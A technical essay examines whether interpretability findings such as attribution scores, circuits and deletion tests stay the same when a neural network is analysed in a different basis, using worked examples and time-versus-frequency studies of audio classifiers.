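# Whether interpretability findings hold when a model is analysed in a different basis

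## Bases, importance scores, circuits and faithfulness tests

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Its findings are mostly about parts of the input or the network. A finding might be that a patch of an image raised the score for "dog", that a neuron responds to French text, or that a small group of units handles verb agreement. The analyst must first choose what counts as a part, and there is usually more than one option. A sound recording, for example, can be described as a list of values over time or as a list of frequencies with their strengths. Similarly, an analyst can read the numbers inside a layer one neuron at a time or along directions that cut across many neurons. The set of directions used to describe these numbers is called a basis, and a finding made in one basis may not hold when the same model is analysed in another.

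The question is difficult partly because "a different basis" can refer to three operations with different consequences. The first is a reversible rewriting that leaves the model unchanged. The second approximates each activation using a long list of learned directions. The third keeps the same coordinates but groups them into larger or smaller units.

### Rewriting that loses nothing

A layer's activation is the list of numbers that the layer passes on for a given input. A list of d numbers is a vector in d-dimensional space. For example, if d = 2 and the activation is (3, 1), a next layer that doubles the first number and ignores the second outputs 6. The same activation can be described by the sum and difference of its two numbers, (4, 2). A next layer that adds these two numbers also outputs 6. No information is lost, because the sum and difference determine the original pair.

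The general case has the same form. Suppose the next layer starts by computing $Wx$ from the activation $x$. Pick any invertible matrix $M$, store $Mx$ in place of $x$, and replace $W$ by $WM^{-1}$. Then

$$(WM^{-1})(Mx) = Wx,$$

so every later step receives the numbers it received before. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the point with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input: scramble them with a random matrix, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and the model is identical although its individual coordinates now mean something else entirely. For hidden layers the usual choice of $M$ is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. For inputs it is often the Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of pure oscillations, or a wavelet transform, which uses short oscillations at many positions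 and scales. There the analyst puts the inverse transform in front of the network, which then accepts frequencies and computes what it always computed.

Engineers rely on this invariance in large language models. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking such models, rotates the vectors that pass between blocks onto their directions of greatest variance, which does not change the model's output, and then deletes the least important directions, which does. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run models at four-bit precision. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step between blocks, interferes with the invariance because it subtracts the average of all coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction into neighbouring weights, leaving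 a simpler normalisation that a rotation does not affect.

The algebra also holds on real hardware. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated all the matrices of a 200-million-parameter language model with that simpler normalisation. Its test loss was about 3.02 before the rotations. They tended to raise the loss, but by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

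### Privileged bases

That many bases give the same outputs does not make them equally natural. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, shows the difference within a single block. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which work on one token at a time, read from this vector and add their results to it. In the textbook form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, an MLP block computes

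$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The first matrix projects the stream up into a much longer vector, the function σ acts on each coordinate of that vector separately, and the second matrix projects the result back down.

The choice of basis matters because of the middle step, σ. If σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) counter-clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry, so rotating back returns (1, −1). A coordinate-wise nonlinearity therefore distinguishes the basis in which it operates from other bases. Researchers call such a basis privileged and call its directions neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, say that the MLP block's activations have a privileged basis before the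 down-projection, but its output after the down-projection does not. The residual stream has no privileged basis either, at least in theory, since every block reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix.

A privileged basis is one in which there is some reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, though Elhage and colleagues stress that this expectation often fails. Other bases are still admissible. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that, in a plain MLP, an analyst can rotate the vector after the ReLU and undo the rotation in the next matrix, leaving the outputs exactly the same.

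The theory can also fail in the other direction, by predicting no special coordinates where some exist. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that in a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. In an arbitrary basis, large values should be spread thinly over all coordinates, and the extremes did disappear after a random rotation. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The rotation does not change the model's function, but training apparently favoured certain coordinates, and a method that examines coordinates one by one will detect that effect.

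### Superposition and learned dictionaries

Researchers look for directions other than individual neurons largely because many neurons are not reliably meaningful. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Features then interfere when they occur together, which is tolerable if each occurs rarely. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features were present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features became sparse, it began to store extra ones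 at oblique angles. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise without it, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where it is absent.

Superposition gives a reason to look for more directions than there are neurons. A learned dictionary is such a set, trained so that a few of its directions at a time add up to approximately the right activation. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues write it as

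$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction (a dictionary feature) and $f_i(x)$ is its activation on this input, which a single layer with a ReLU computes from $x$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

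While a sparse autoencoder describes one vector, a transcoder imitates a computation by predicting an MLP block's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

None of these is strictly a change of basis, because each is only approximate and leaves an error. Leaving out that error produces a different model. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy prompts did not inflate the figure.)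 Adding the error back for a particular prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen at their original values, restores the outputs exactly. But part of the computation is then in a term that nobody can interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues caution that equal outputs do not guarantee equal mechanisms.

Unlike a rotation, which is a known matrix that somebody chose, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the result of an optimisation. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as a learned change of basis and argue that good reconstruction shows only that a particular dictionary works, and another might work as well.

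### Larger and smaller units

Grouping a model's units involves no new directions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) sorts the units that researchers intervene on into whole layers, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions or subspaces that do not line up with neurons. Attention blocks divide naturally into heads, each with its own pattern of attention over tokens, and a block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Choosing blocks, heads or neurons does not change any number in the model, but it determines which numbers an experimenter can remove separately. Two neurons with opposite effects may each look important alone, while the group that contains both appears to have little effect. A disagreement between a study of heads and a study of neurons may therefore have nothing to do with rotated or learned directions, although people often describe both kinds of disagreement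 in the same terms.

### Attribution scores

Once the units are fixed, an attribution method gives each of them a number for its contribution to a particular output. Write $F(x)$ for the output, for instance the score of one class, and $x_i$ for the coordinates of the input. The simplest method multiplies each coordinate by the slope of the output along it:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

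In a linear model, gradient times input equals coefficient times value, which is a sensible importance score. In a deep network, the gradient at $x$ can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

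Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The reference represents absence and is typically a black image or a zero vector. Much of the literature calls it the baseline, but "replacement value" is clearer because the same choice arises when a test removes features.

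Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores, even if they are built differently. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, so rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next cannot alter the scores of the input pixels. Changing the coordinates that are scored can alter the scores, and the requirement does not cover that change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces disagreements between attribution methods to five choices, including the reference, the path from reference to input, and the definition of a feature's absence. The framework takes the list of features as given, and the choice of coordinates is not among the five.

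Importance scores from different methods differ a good deal even in the same basis. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire change to $x_1$, while the Shapley method, which averages each variable's effect over the possible orders of switching the variables on, assigns half to each. Sarpong and Commey report that, in a comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A mismatch between two bases is informative only if it is larger than the disagreement between methods within one basis.

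### Circuits, ablation and tests of faithfulness

Attribution scores rank units, while a circuit describes how they work together. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation, made of units and the connections between them, that is thought to carry out one behaviour. A well-known example consists of attention heads that continue repeated text. If "A B C" occurred earlier and "A B" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the earlier C and raises the probability that C comes next. The units of a circuit may be heads, neurons or dictionary features, so every circuit depends on a choice of basis. Its size also depends on how units are counted. Arora and colleagues, for example, count one neuron at two token positions as two units. Circuit sizes are therefore hard to compare across studies without knowing which units each study used and how it counted them.

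Researchers check circuits by ablation, fixing a unit at zero, at its average over many inputs, or at its value on another input. A circuit counts as faithful if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and as complete if ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour.

Deletion and insertion tests apply the same reasoning to attribution scores. A deletion test removes features from the input in order from highest score to lowest and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from an input with everything removed and restores features in the same order. A method does well if the output falls early in the first test and recovers early in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to a test of this kind in 2017 because an image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may drop for that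 reason alone. The choice of what replaces the removed features can also change which method performs best, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025).

Whoever designs a faithfulness test also has to choose a basis for it. In an image, for example, the test could delete pixels, which changes individual points, or frequencies, which removes ripples from the whole picture. The coordinates in which a test removes things are its perturbation basis. A method that assigns its scores in those same coordinates may have a same-basis advantage, meaning that it does better on the test because the coordinates match, regardless of how well it describes the model.

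### What it could mean for a finding to survive

Joshi and colleagues suggest treating as established only what is common to all the descriptions of a model that fit the available evidence equally well. Reversible changes of basis produce many such descriptions, since they all reproduce the model's outputs exactly. At least four things could stay constant across these descriptions.

1. The total. The scores in both bases may add up to the same number. For integrated gradients completeness secures this, provided the two analyses use the same reference point. It is the weakest sense, as it places no constraint on any single score.
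2. The ranking of methods. If one attribution method beats another in a deletion test on pixels, it may or may not beat it when the test deletes frequencies.
3. The number of important units. A behaviour that depends on a few dozen neurons might depend on a few dozen dictionary features, or on thousands of rotated coordinates. A claim that a computation is "sparse" is a claim of this sort. A large dictionary offers far more units to choose from than a layer has neurons, so equal counts need not mean equally simple explanations.
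4. The account in words. Two analyses might both conclude that the model first works out which state a city belongs to and then recalls that state's capital, without having a single unit in common. This is usually what people want from an explanation, and it is the hardest to check, because somebody has to put the units into words before there is anything to compare.

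## One function scored in two coordinate systems

A function of two variables is enough to show that importance scores can change while the function stays the same. Take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the rotated coordinates

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The replacement value is zero throughout. The origin has coordinates (0, 0) in both systems, so both analyses compare the input with the same reference.

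### Two worked examples

Let $f=x_1+x_2$ and let the input be (1, 1), so that the output is 2. Both slopes equal 1 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates, the same function is $\sqrt2\,u$ and the same input is (√2, 0). The slope along u is √2 and the distance from the reference is √2, so u scores 2. The function does not depend on v, so v scores 0. The total score is split equally between two variables in the original coordinates but goes entirely to u in the rotated ones, because u is the sum $x_1+x_2$ multiplied by a constant.

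A stronger example is $f=x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 0), where the output is 0. On the line from the origin to (2, 0), the slope along $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is zero throughout, and $x_2$ does not change, so both scores are 0. In the rotated coordinates, the function is $(u^2-v^2)/2$ and the input is (√2, √2). The slope along u equals u, which averages √2/2 over the line, and multiplying by the distance √2 gives a score of +1. The same calculation for v gives −1. An analyst working in $x_1$ and $x_2$ would report that neither coordinate mattered, while one working in u and v would report that both mattered and their effects cancelled.

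Shapley values agree with integrated gradients in both examples. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the version that applies here, in which a variable that is "off" takes its reference value. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0), the output is zero whichever variables are on, so both score 0. Switching u on raises the output by 1 and switching v on lowers it by 1, regardless of whether the other variable is on, so u scores 1 and v scores −1.

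Any method that obeys four axioms must return these scores. Three of the axioms are completeness, linearity (the scores of a sum of functions are the sums of their scores) and the dummy axiom (a variable that the function ignores scores zero). The fourth, non-decreasing positivity, requires that no score be negative if the output never falls on the way from reference to input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) added it in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* to repair an earlier uniqueness claim, which had wrongly relied on a theorem about costs that never decrease. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0), the output is constant on the way, so neither score can be negative, and completeness makes them sum to zero, so both are zero. In u and v, the function is the sum of $u^2/2$ and $-v^2/2$. Each part ignores one variable, so the axioms force scores of +1 for u and −1 for v. Switching to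 another method that obeys the four axioms therefore cannot remove the mismatch.

The coordinates can even determine whether two methods give different results. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients and Shapley values differ, as the previous section described. In the rotated coordinates, the function is $(u-|v|)/\sqrt2$, which is a sum of one-variable functions, so both methods give (2, −1).

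| Function and input | Method | Scores for $x_1, x_2$ | Scores for $u, v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1+x_2$ at (1, 1) | either | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0) | either | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | Shapley | (½, ½) | (2, −1) |

### The transformation rule

Now let $z=Tx$ for any invertible matrix $T$. Write $\Delta=x-x'$ for the displacement from the reference and $s$ for the gradient averaged along the straight line between them. The integrated-gradients score of $x_i$ is then $\Delta_i s_i$. In the new coordinates the displacement is $T\Delta$, provided the analyst also moves the reference to $Tx'$. By the chain rule, gradients transform with the inverse transpose:

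$$\Delta\;\to\;T\Delta,\qquad s\;\to\;(T^{-1})^{\top}s .$$

A linear map sends straight lines to straight lines, so the averaging is unaffected. The total of the scores is then

$$(T\Delta)^{\top}(T^{-1})^{\top}s=\Delta^{\top}s=f(x)-f(x'),$$

the same as before. The individual products have no such protection. For u and v they work out as

$$\tfrac12(\Delta_1s_1+\Delta_2s_2)\;\pm\;\tfrac12(\Delta_1s_2+\Delta_2s_1),$$

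with plus for u and minus for v. The first bracket is the old total. The second contains cross terms, the displacement of one variable times the slope along the other, which do not appear in the old scores at all. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0), the displacement is (2, 0) and the average gradient is (0, 1), so the old total is 0 and the cross terms add up to 2. The rule also holds for the Fourier transform, with complex entries in $T$.

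Maps that rescale, flip or reorder coordinates create no cross terms, and only these maps preserve every score for every function and input. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for groups of coordinates. The product of a perturbation and a gradient, summed within a block of coordinates, is unchanged by any invertible map that does not mix the blocks. For example, an 8-by-8 image patch has the same total integrated-gradients score in pixels as in the patch-by-patch cosine transform that JPEG uses.

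That work also illustrates the cancellation more concretely. An image consists of background $b$ and foreground $f$, and two hidden units compute $h_1=10b+f$ and $h_2=-b+f$. The readout $\tfrac1{11}h_1+\tfrac{10}{11}h_2$ equals $f$ exactly, so the background has no effect on the output. When $b=1$ and $f=0$, background and foreground both score zero, while the two hidden units score +10/11 and −10/11. Somebody inspecting the hidden units would see two large contributions that exist only because both units carry a background signal that the readout removes.

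### Why a heat map cannot be converted

A heat map displays only the products $\Delta_i s_i$. Suppose it shows (0, 0) for the input (2, 0). The scores in u and v are (1, −1) if the function is $x_1x_2$, but (0, 0) if it is the constant zero. The scores in u and v therefore cannot be calculated from the heat map alone.

Scores of the form "input times coefficient" can be converted to another basis if the analyst has kept the displacement and the average gradient as separate lists. The analyst transforms each list and then multiplies them, which requires two numbers per coordinate instead of one. If the input and reference are known, dividing a score by its displacement recovers the coefficient, except where the displacement is zero. With a black reference image, the displacement is zero at every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives such pixels a score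 of zero even if the picture is of a blackbird and the model uses them. The coefficients for these pixels can't be recovered from the scores, and in another basis they may contribute to many scores.

Shapley values are even less convenient because they depend on the output at mixtures of the input and the reference, and a different basis produces different mixtures. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), the original analysis evaluates the function at (1, 0) and (0, 3). The rotated analysis evaluates it at (2, 2) and (−1, 1), which requires running the model again.

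Plotting a raw gradient as though it were an input causes a related problem, because the two transform differently when the basis changes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish directions added to an activation, which transform with $T$, from linear probes that read a value from it, which transform with the inverse transpose. Gradients transform like probes. Yao, Li and Liu prove that in two or more dimensions, no nonzero conversion from probes to directions respects all invertible changes of basis. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and it then respects only the maps that preserve that inner product, such as rotations.

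### What the invariance axioms cover

Several axioms in the attribution literature require scores to stay the same when something irrelevant changes. One of them, implementation invariance, requires the same function to always get the same scores. It does not apply here because $x_1x_2$ and $(u^2-v^2)/2$ are different functions of their own arguments.

It also doesn't protect scores inside the network. An attention head compares tokens using the product of two matrices, so multiplying one by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ changes no output, but it rescales their gradients in opposite directions. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that such rescalings can produce any ranking of a model's heads by gradient size, as long as the gradients are nonzero. In one sentiment classifier, a gradient-based pruning rule removed a different four of the 22 heads from each of two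 versions with identical predictions. After pruning, one version was 50.92 per cent accurate and the other 94.84 per cent. Multiplying each gradient by its weight cancels this rescaling, for the same reason that $\Delta_i s_i$ survives a change of units, but it would not cancel a transformation that mixes coordinates.

Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's score not depend on its units or zero point. In the standard example, used in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) and by Sundararajan and Najmi, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose the output rises by 3 per degree Celsius, the input is 20 °C and the reference is 0 °C, so the score is 60. In Fahrenheit the slope is 3/1.8 and the displacement is 68 − 32 = 36, so the score is still 60. If the reference were reset to 0 °F instead of converted to 32 °F, the score would be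 about 113. The axiom covers only affine changes to one feature at a time. If $x_1$ is replaced by its square, the integrated gradients scores for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) change from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅔), because the straight path in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones. Shapley values with a fixed reference stay at (½, ½).

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested saliency methods by adding a constant to every input. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They gave a second network the same weights but inputs from −1 to 0, and adjusted its first-layer biases so that every prediction stayed the same. Raw gradients were identical in the two networks. Gradient times input differed, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input. Integrated gradients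 failed the test with a zero vector as reference and passed with a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both references, and the pattern appeared in the heat map.

These failures all come from the choice of reference. If the reference shifts with the input, displacements and gradients do not change. A black reference image does this automatically when the shift is uniform. Integrated gradients would also have passed the checkerboard test if the reference had been a black image with the checkerboard added. Matching the reference does not fix the examples in u and v, because any rotation already maps zero to zero and the scores still change.

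None of these axioms covers a map that mixes coordinates. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) single out integrated gradients using several sets of axioms, none of which includes rotation invariance. One axiom, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. This determines the scores in the original coordinates but does not relate them to scores in new coordinates.

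The closest thing to a mixing axiom comes from economics, where integrated gradients originated as a way of dividing the cost of joint production among goods. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) considers a producer of red and blue cars whose costs depend only on the total number of cars. Its consistency axiom gives each colour the price a car would have if colour were ignored. Another axiom prices a bundle of two goods at the sum of their prices. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) keeps the consistency axiom for certain cost functions with kinks. These axioms link different coordinate systems, but they constrain the price per unit, which corresponds to the average slope $s$, whereas a score corresponds to price times quantity. Quantities of goods are also never negative, so a coordinate like $x_1-x_2$ does not arise.

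Some theorems cover general linear maps, but they apply to methods that do not score coordinates the analyst has chosen. Kim scores the product of two matrices as a whole, so the score stays the same under any invertible mixing of the coordinates between them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) derives an "interaction basis" from the network itself. Applying any invertible linear map to a layer's activations leads to the same final basis, up to reflections, unless certain eigenvalues coincide.

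### Defective scores, or different questions

Kindermans and colleagues call a method unreliable if its explanations respond to something that does not affect the prediction. A change of basis does not affect the prediction, so the scores are unreliable by that standard. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that a quantity computed from an internal representation belongs to the parameterisation if it changes when the parameters are rewritten without changing the model's function. In standard attention, for instance, any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of a head's queries without changing the function, provided its inverse transpose is applied to the keys. The score of a single query coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of matrix.

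The other reading is that the choice of coordinates is part of what a score measures. Scoring $x_1$ measures what happens when $x_1$ goes to zero and $x_2$ stays fixed. Scoring $u$ measures what happens when $u$ goes to zero and $v$ stays fixed, which at (2, 0) leads to (1, −1), a point that a deletion test on $x_1$ and $x_2$ never reaches. Both results are true of $f$. Sarpong and Commey take this view of the reference. In their view, different references correspond to different questions, and the dependence is a failure only if the researcher conceals the choice or presents the result as canonical. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls feature attribution "a problem of representation", although it is mainly concerned with how to split a function into parts that belong to subsets of the variables.

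The second reading seems right for inputs. Rewriting a network's parameters does not change what a pixel is, so the argument about parameterisation does not apply to pixel scores, and a user may have good reasons to ask about pixels. The first reading is stronger for hidden coordinates that the architecture leaves free, because nobody has a reason to ask about one arbitrary coordinate rather than another. In either case, a report of the scores has to name the coordinates. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 0), it is correct to report that neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ mattered relative to zero, but incorrect to report that nothing about the input mattered, since the sum and the difference each moved the output by 1.

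## Audio and time-series classifiers explained in time and in frequency

A digital recording is a list of pressure readings, several thousand per second, which many audio classifiers take as input. A single reading means little to a listener, who hears pitch and rhythm. Suppose a network only has to tell a low tone from a high one. A method that scores time points will spread importance across the whole recording, because the tone is present throughout. If we analyse the same trained network with a method that scores frequencies, it can put nearly all the importance on one frequency.

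### Inserting a transform and its inverse

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, obtain both maps from one model. They start with a classifier $f$ that reads a signal $x$ of $N$ time points. In front of its first layer they place a transform $T$ and then its inverse. The two cancel, so

$$f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)=f(x),$$

and the model needs no retraining. The part after $T$ is now a function of the transformed signal, and any attribution method can score its inputs. If $T$ is the discrete Fourier transform, these inputs are frequencies, each with an amplitude $r_k$ and a phase $\varphi_k$ (its position in the cycle at the start).

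Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions. LRP normally ends with a relevance $R_n$ for every time point, and the inspection layer adds one more step. Each time point is a sum over frequencies,

$$x_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_k r_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big),$$

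so frequency $k$ takes the same share of $R_n$ as it supplied of $x_n$:

$$R_k=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

The published formula has a minus sign before the phase and omits $1/\sqrt N$, but the scores add up in the form given here. The ratio $R_n/x_n$ is the coefficient that multiplies $x_n to give the score $R_n$, so this formula is the previous section's general transformation rule applied to the Fourier transform. Summing over $k$ turns the cosine terms back into $x_n$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_k R_k=\sum_n R_n$, so the total relevance is the same in both domains.

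A time-frequency version cuts the signal into windows and transforms each one, which gives a relevance score for every frequency in every window. The total relevance is again conserved, but the relevance within each stretch of time is conserved only if the windows are rectangular and don't overlap.

### A test with a known answer

To check the method, Vielhaben and colleagues built signals of 2,560 points from oscillations with fewer than 60 cycles each, plus noise. They labelled each signal by which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 it contained, giving 16 classes. A small network trained on the raw time points reached 99.9 per cent accuracy under weak noise and 99.7 per cent under strong noise. A network this accurate presumably uses those four frequencies, so a good explanation should put its positive relevance on the ones that are present.

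LRP spread relevance fairly evenly over the signal in the time domain. In the frequency domain, it placed 94 per cent of the positive relevance on the right frequencies under weak noise and 80 per cent under strong noise. The drop came from small scores above frequency 60, where there is only noise. Under weak noise, the time-frequency maps placed less of the positive relevance on the right frequencies because short windows blur neighbouring frequencies together. The share was 36 per cent with windows a tenth as long as the signal, 67 per cent with a quarter and 80 per cent with a half.

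The test can't show that the time map is wrong, because a steady tone has no correct location in time. It also scores absent frequencies as zero, because their amplitude is zero. Yet the network has to detect that 16 is absent to recognise a signal that contains frequency 5 but not 16.

Methods can disagree on this task even when they all score frequencies. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) trained a somewhat deeper network on the same kind of signals. Their method runs the classifier 3,000 times, each time silencing a random half of the frequencies. A frequency scores highly if the correct class tends to keep a high probability when that frequency is left in. They measured what share of the top-scoring frequencies were right. For the network trained with weak noise, the share was 100 per cent for FreqRISE and 99.1 per cent for both LRP and integrated gradients. For the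 network trained with strong noise, it was still 100 per cent for FreqRISE, but fell to 63.8 per cent for LRP and 52.4 per cent for integrated gradients.

### What the frequency map adds for real signals

AudioMNIST is a set of 30,000 recordings of digits spoken by 60 people. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on the raw waveforms to classify the speaker's sex, with 92 per cent accuracy. For a female voice, the time map was nearly uniform over the loud part of the recording. The frequency map had peaks at a fundamental between 180 and 200 Hz and at its harmonics, the multiples of that frequency. This pattern, which could not be seen in the time map, matches what phoneticians know about female voices.

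A shared set of coordinates also lets us compare models with different inputs. A second network, trained on frequency amplitudes, was 98 per cent accurate, but its frequency maps had an average correlation of only 0.43 with those of the waveform network. The waveform network used the fundamental and one or two harmonics, while the second network relied mostly on the fundamental.

The frequency map can also reveal when a classifier has learned a shortcut. The researchers added noise to all the training recordings of "zero", and the trained digit classifier then labelled 98 per cent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The classifier's time map differed from that of a normally trained network mainly at the beginning and end, where nobody is speaking. Its frequency map was concentrated below 50 Hz, where much of the added noise lay.

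The second case, a heartbeat classifier, is less clear. For a normal beat, the time and time-frequency maps highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would examine. The frequency map put much of the relevance on frequency zero, which is the signal's mean, and the mean was the top-scoring component for 44.3 per cent of beats in the test set. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut. But the mean's high score depends on using a zero signal as the reference. If the reference were a flat line at the beat's own mean, integrated gradients would give frequency zero a score of zero. Shifting beats up and down and checking whether the predicted class changes would test more directly whether the model relies on the mean.

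### Removing features in three domains

Vielhaben and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests in each domain, but only on the AudioMNIST digit classifier. They set removed features to zero and plotted the probability of the true class against the percentage of features changed. The full set of features was $N$ points in time, $N/2$ frequencies in frequency (the other half mirror them), and $N/H\cdot N/2$ cells in time-frequency, where $H$ is the window length. With $N=8{,}000$ and $H=800$, one per cent is 80 time points, 40 frequencies or 400 cells.

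The table gives the area under each curve, drawn with a square-root horizontal axis, and the entropy of each map, which is low if a few features hold most of the relevance. The sensitivity method uses only the size of the gradient. Each cell lists the values for time, frequency and time-frequency, in that order.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
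| LRP | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.31 | 6.69 / 6.00 / 7.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 / 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.32 / 0.31 | 7.14 / 6.97 / 8.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 / 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.33 | 7.19 / 7.03 / 8.58 |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.59 / 0.59 | 6.13 / 7.66 / 9.96 |

Vielhaben and colleagues report the same ranking of methods in every domain, with LRP first, followed by integrated gradients, gradient times input, and sensitivity. LRP was first or tied for first everywhere, but the rest of the ranking did not hold in the time-domain insertion test, where sensitivity came second, well ahead of integrated gradients and gradient times input.

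They mainly used entropy to judge which domain was most informative to the model. For every method except sensitivity, frequency had the lowest entropy, followed by time and then time-frequency. But entropy tends to grow with the number of features. For sensitivity, the time-frequency map repeats the frequency map once for each of ten windows, which raises its entropy by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Dividing each entropy by the largest value possible for that number of features adjusts for this. For LRP, the result is 74 per cent in time, 72 in frequency and 69 in time-frequency. For integrated gradients, it is 79, 84 and 80. Frequency no longer has the lowest value for either method, so its lower entropy seems to reflect its smaller number of features.

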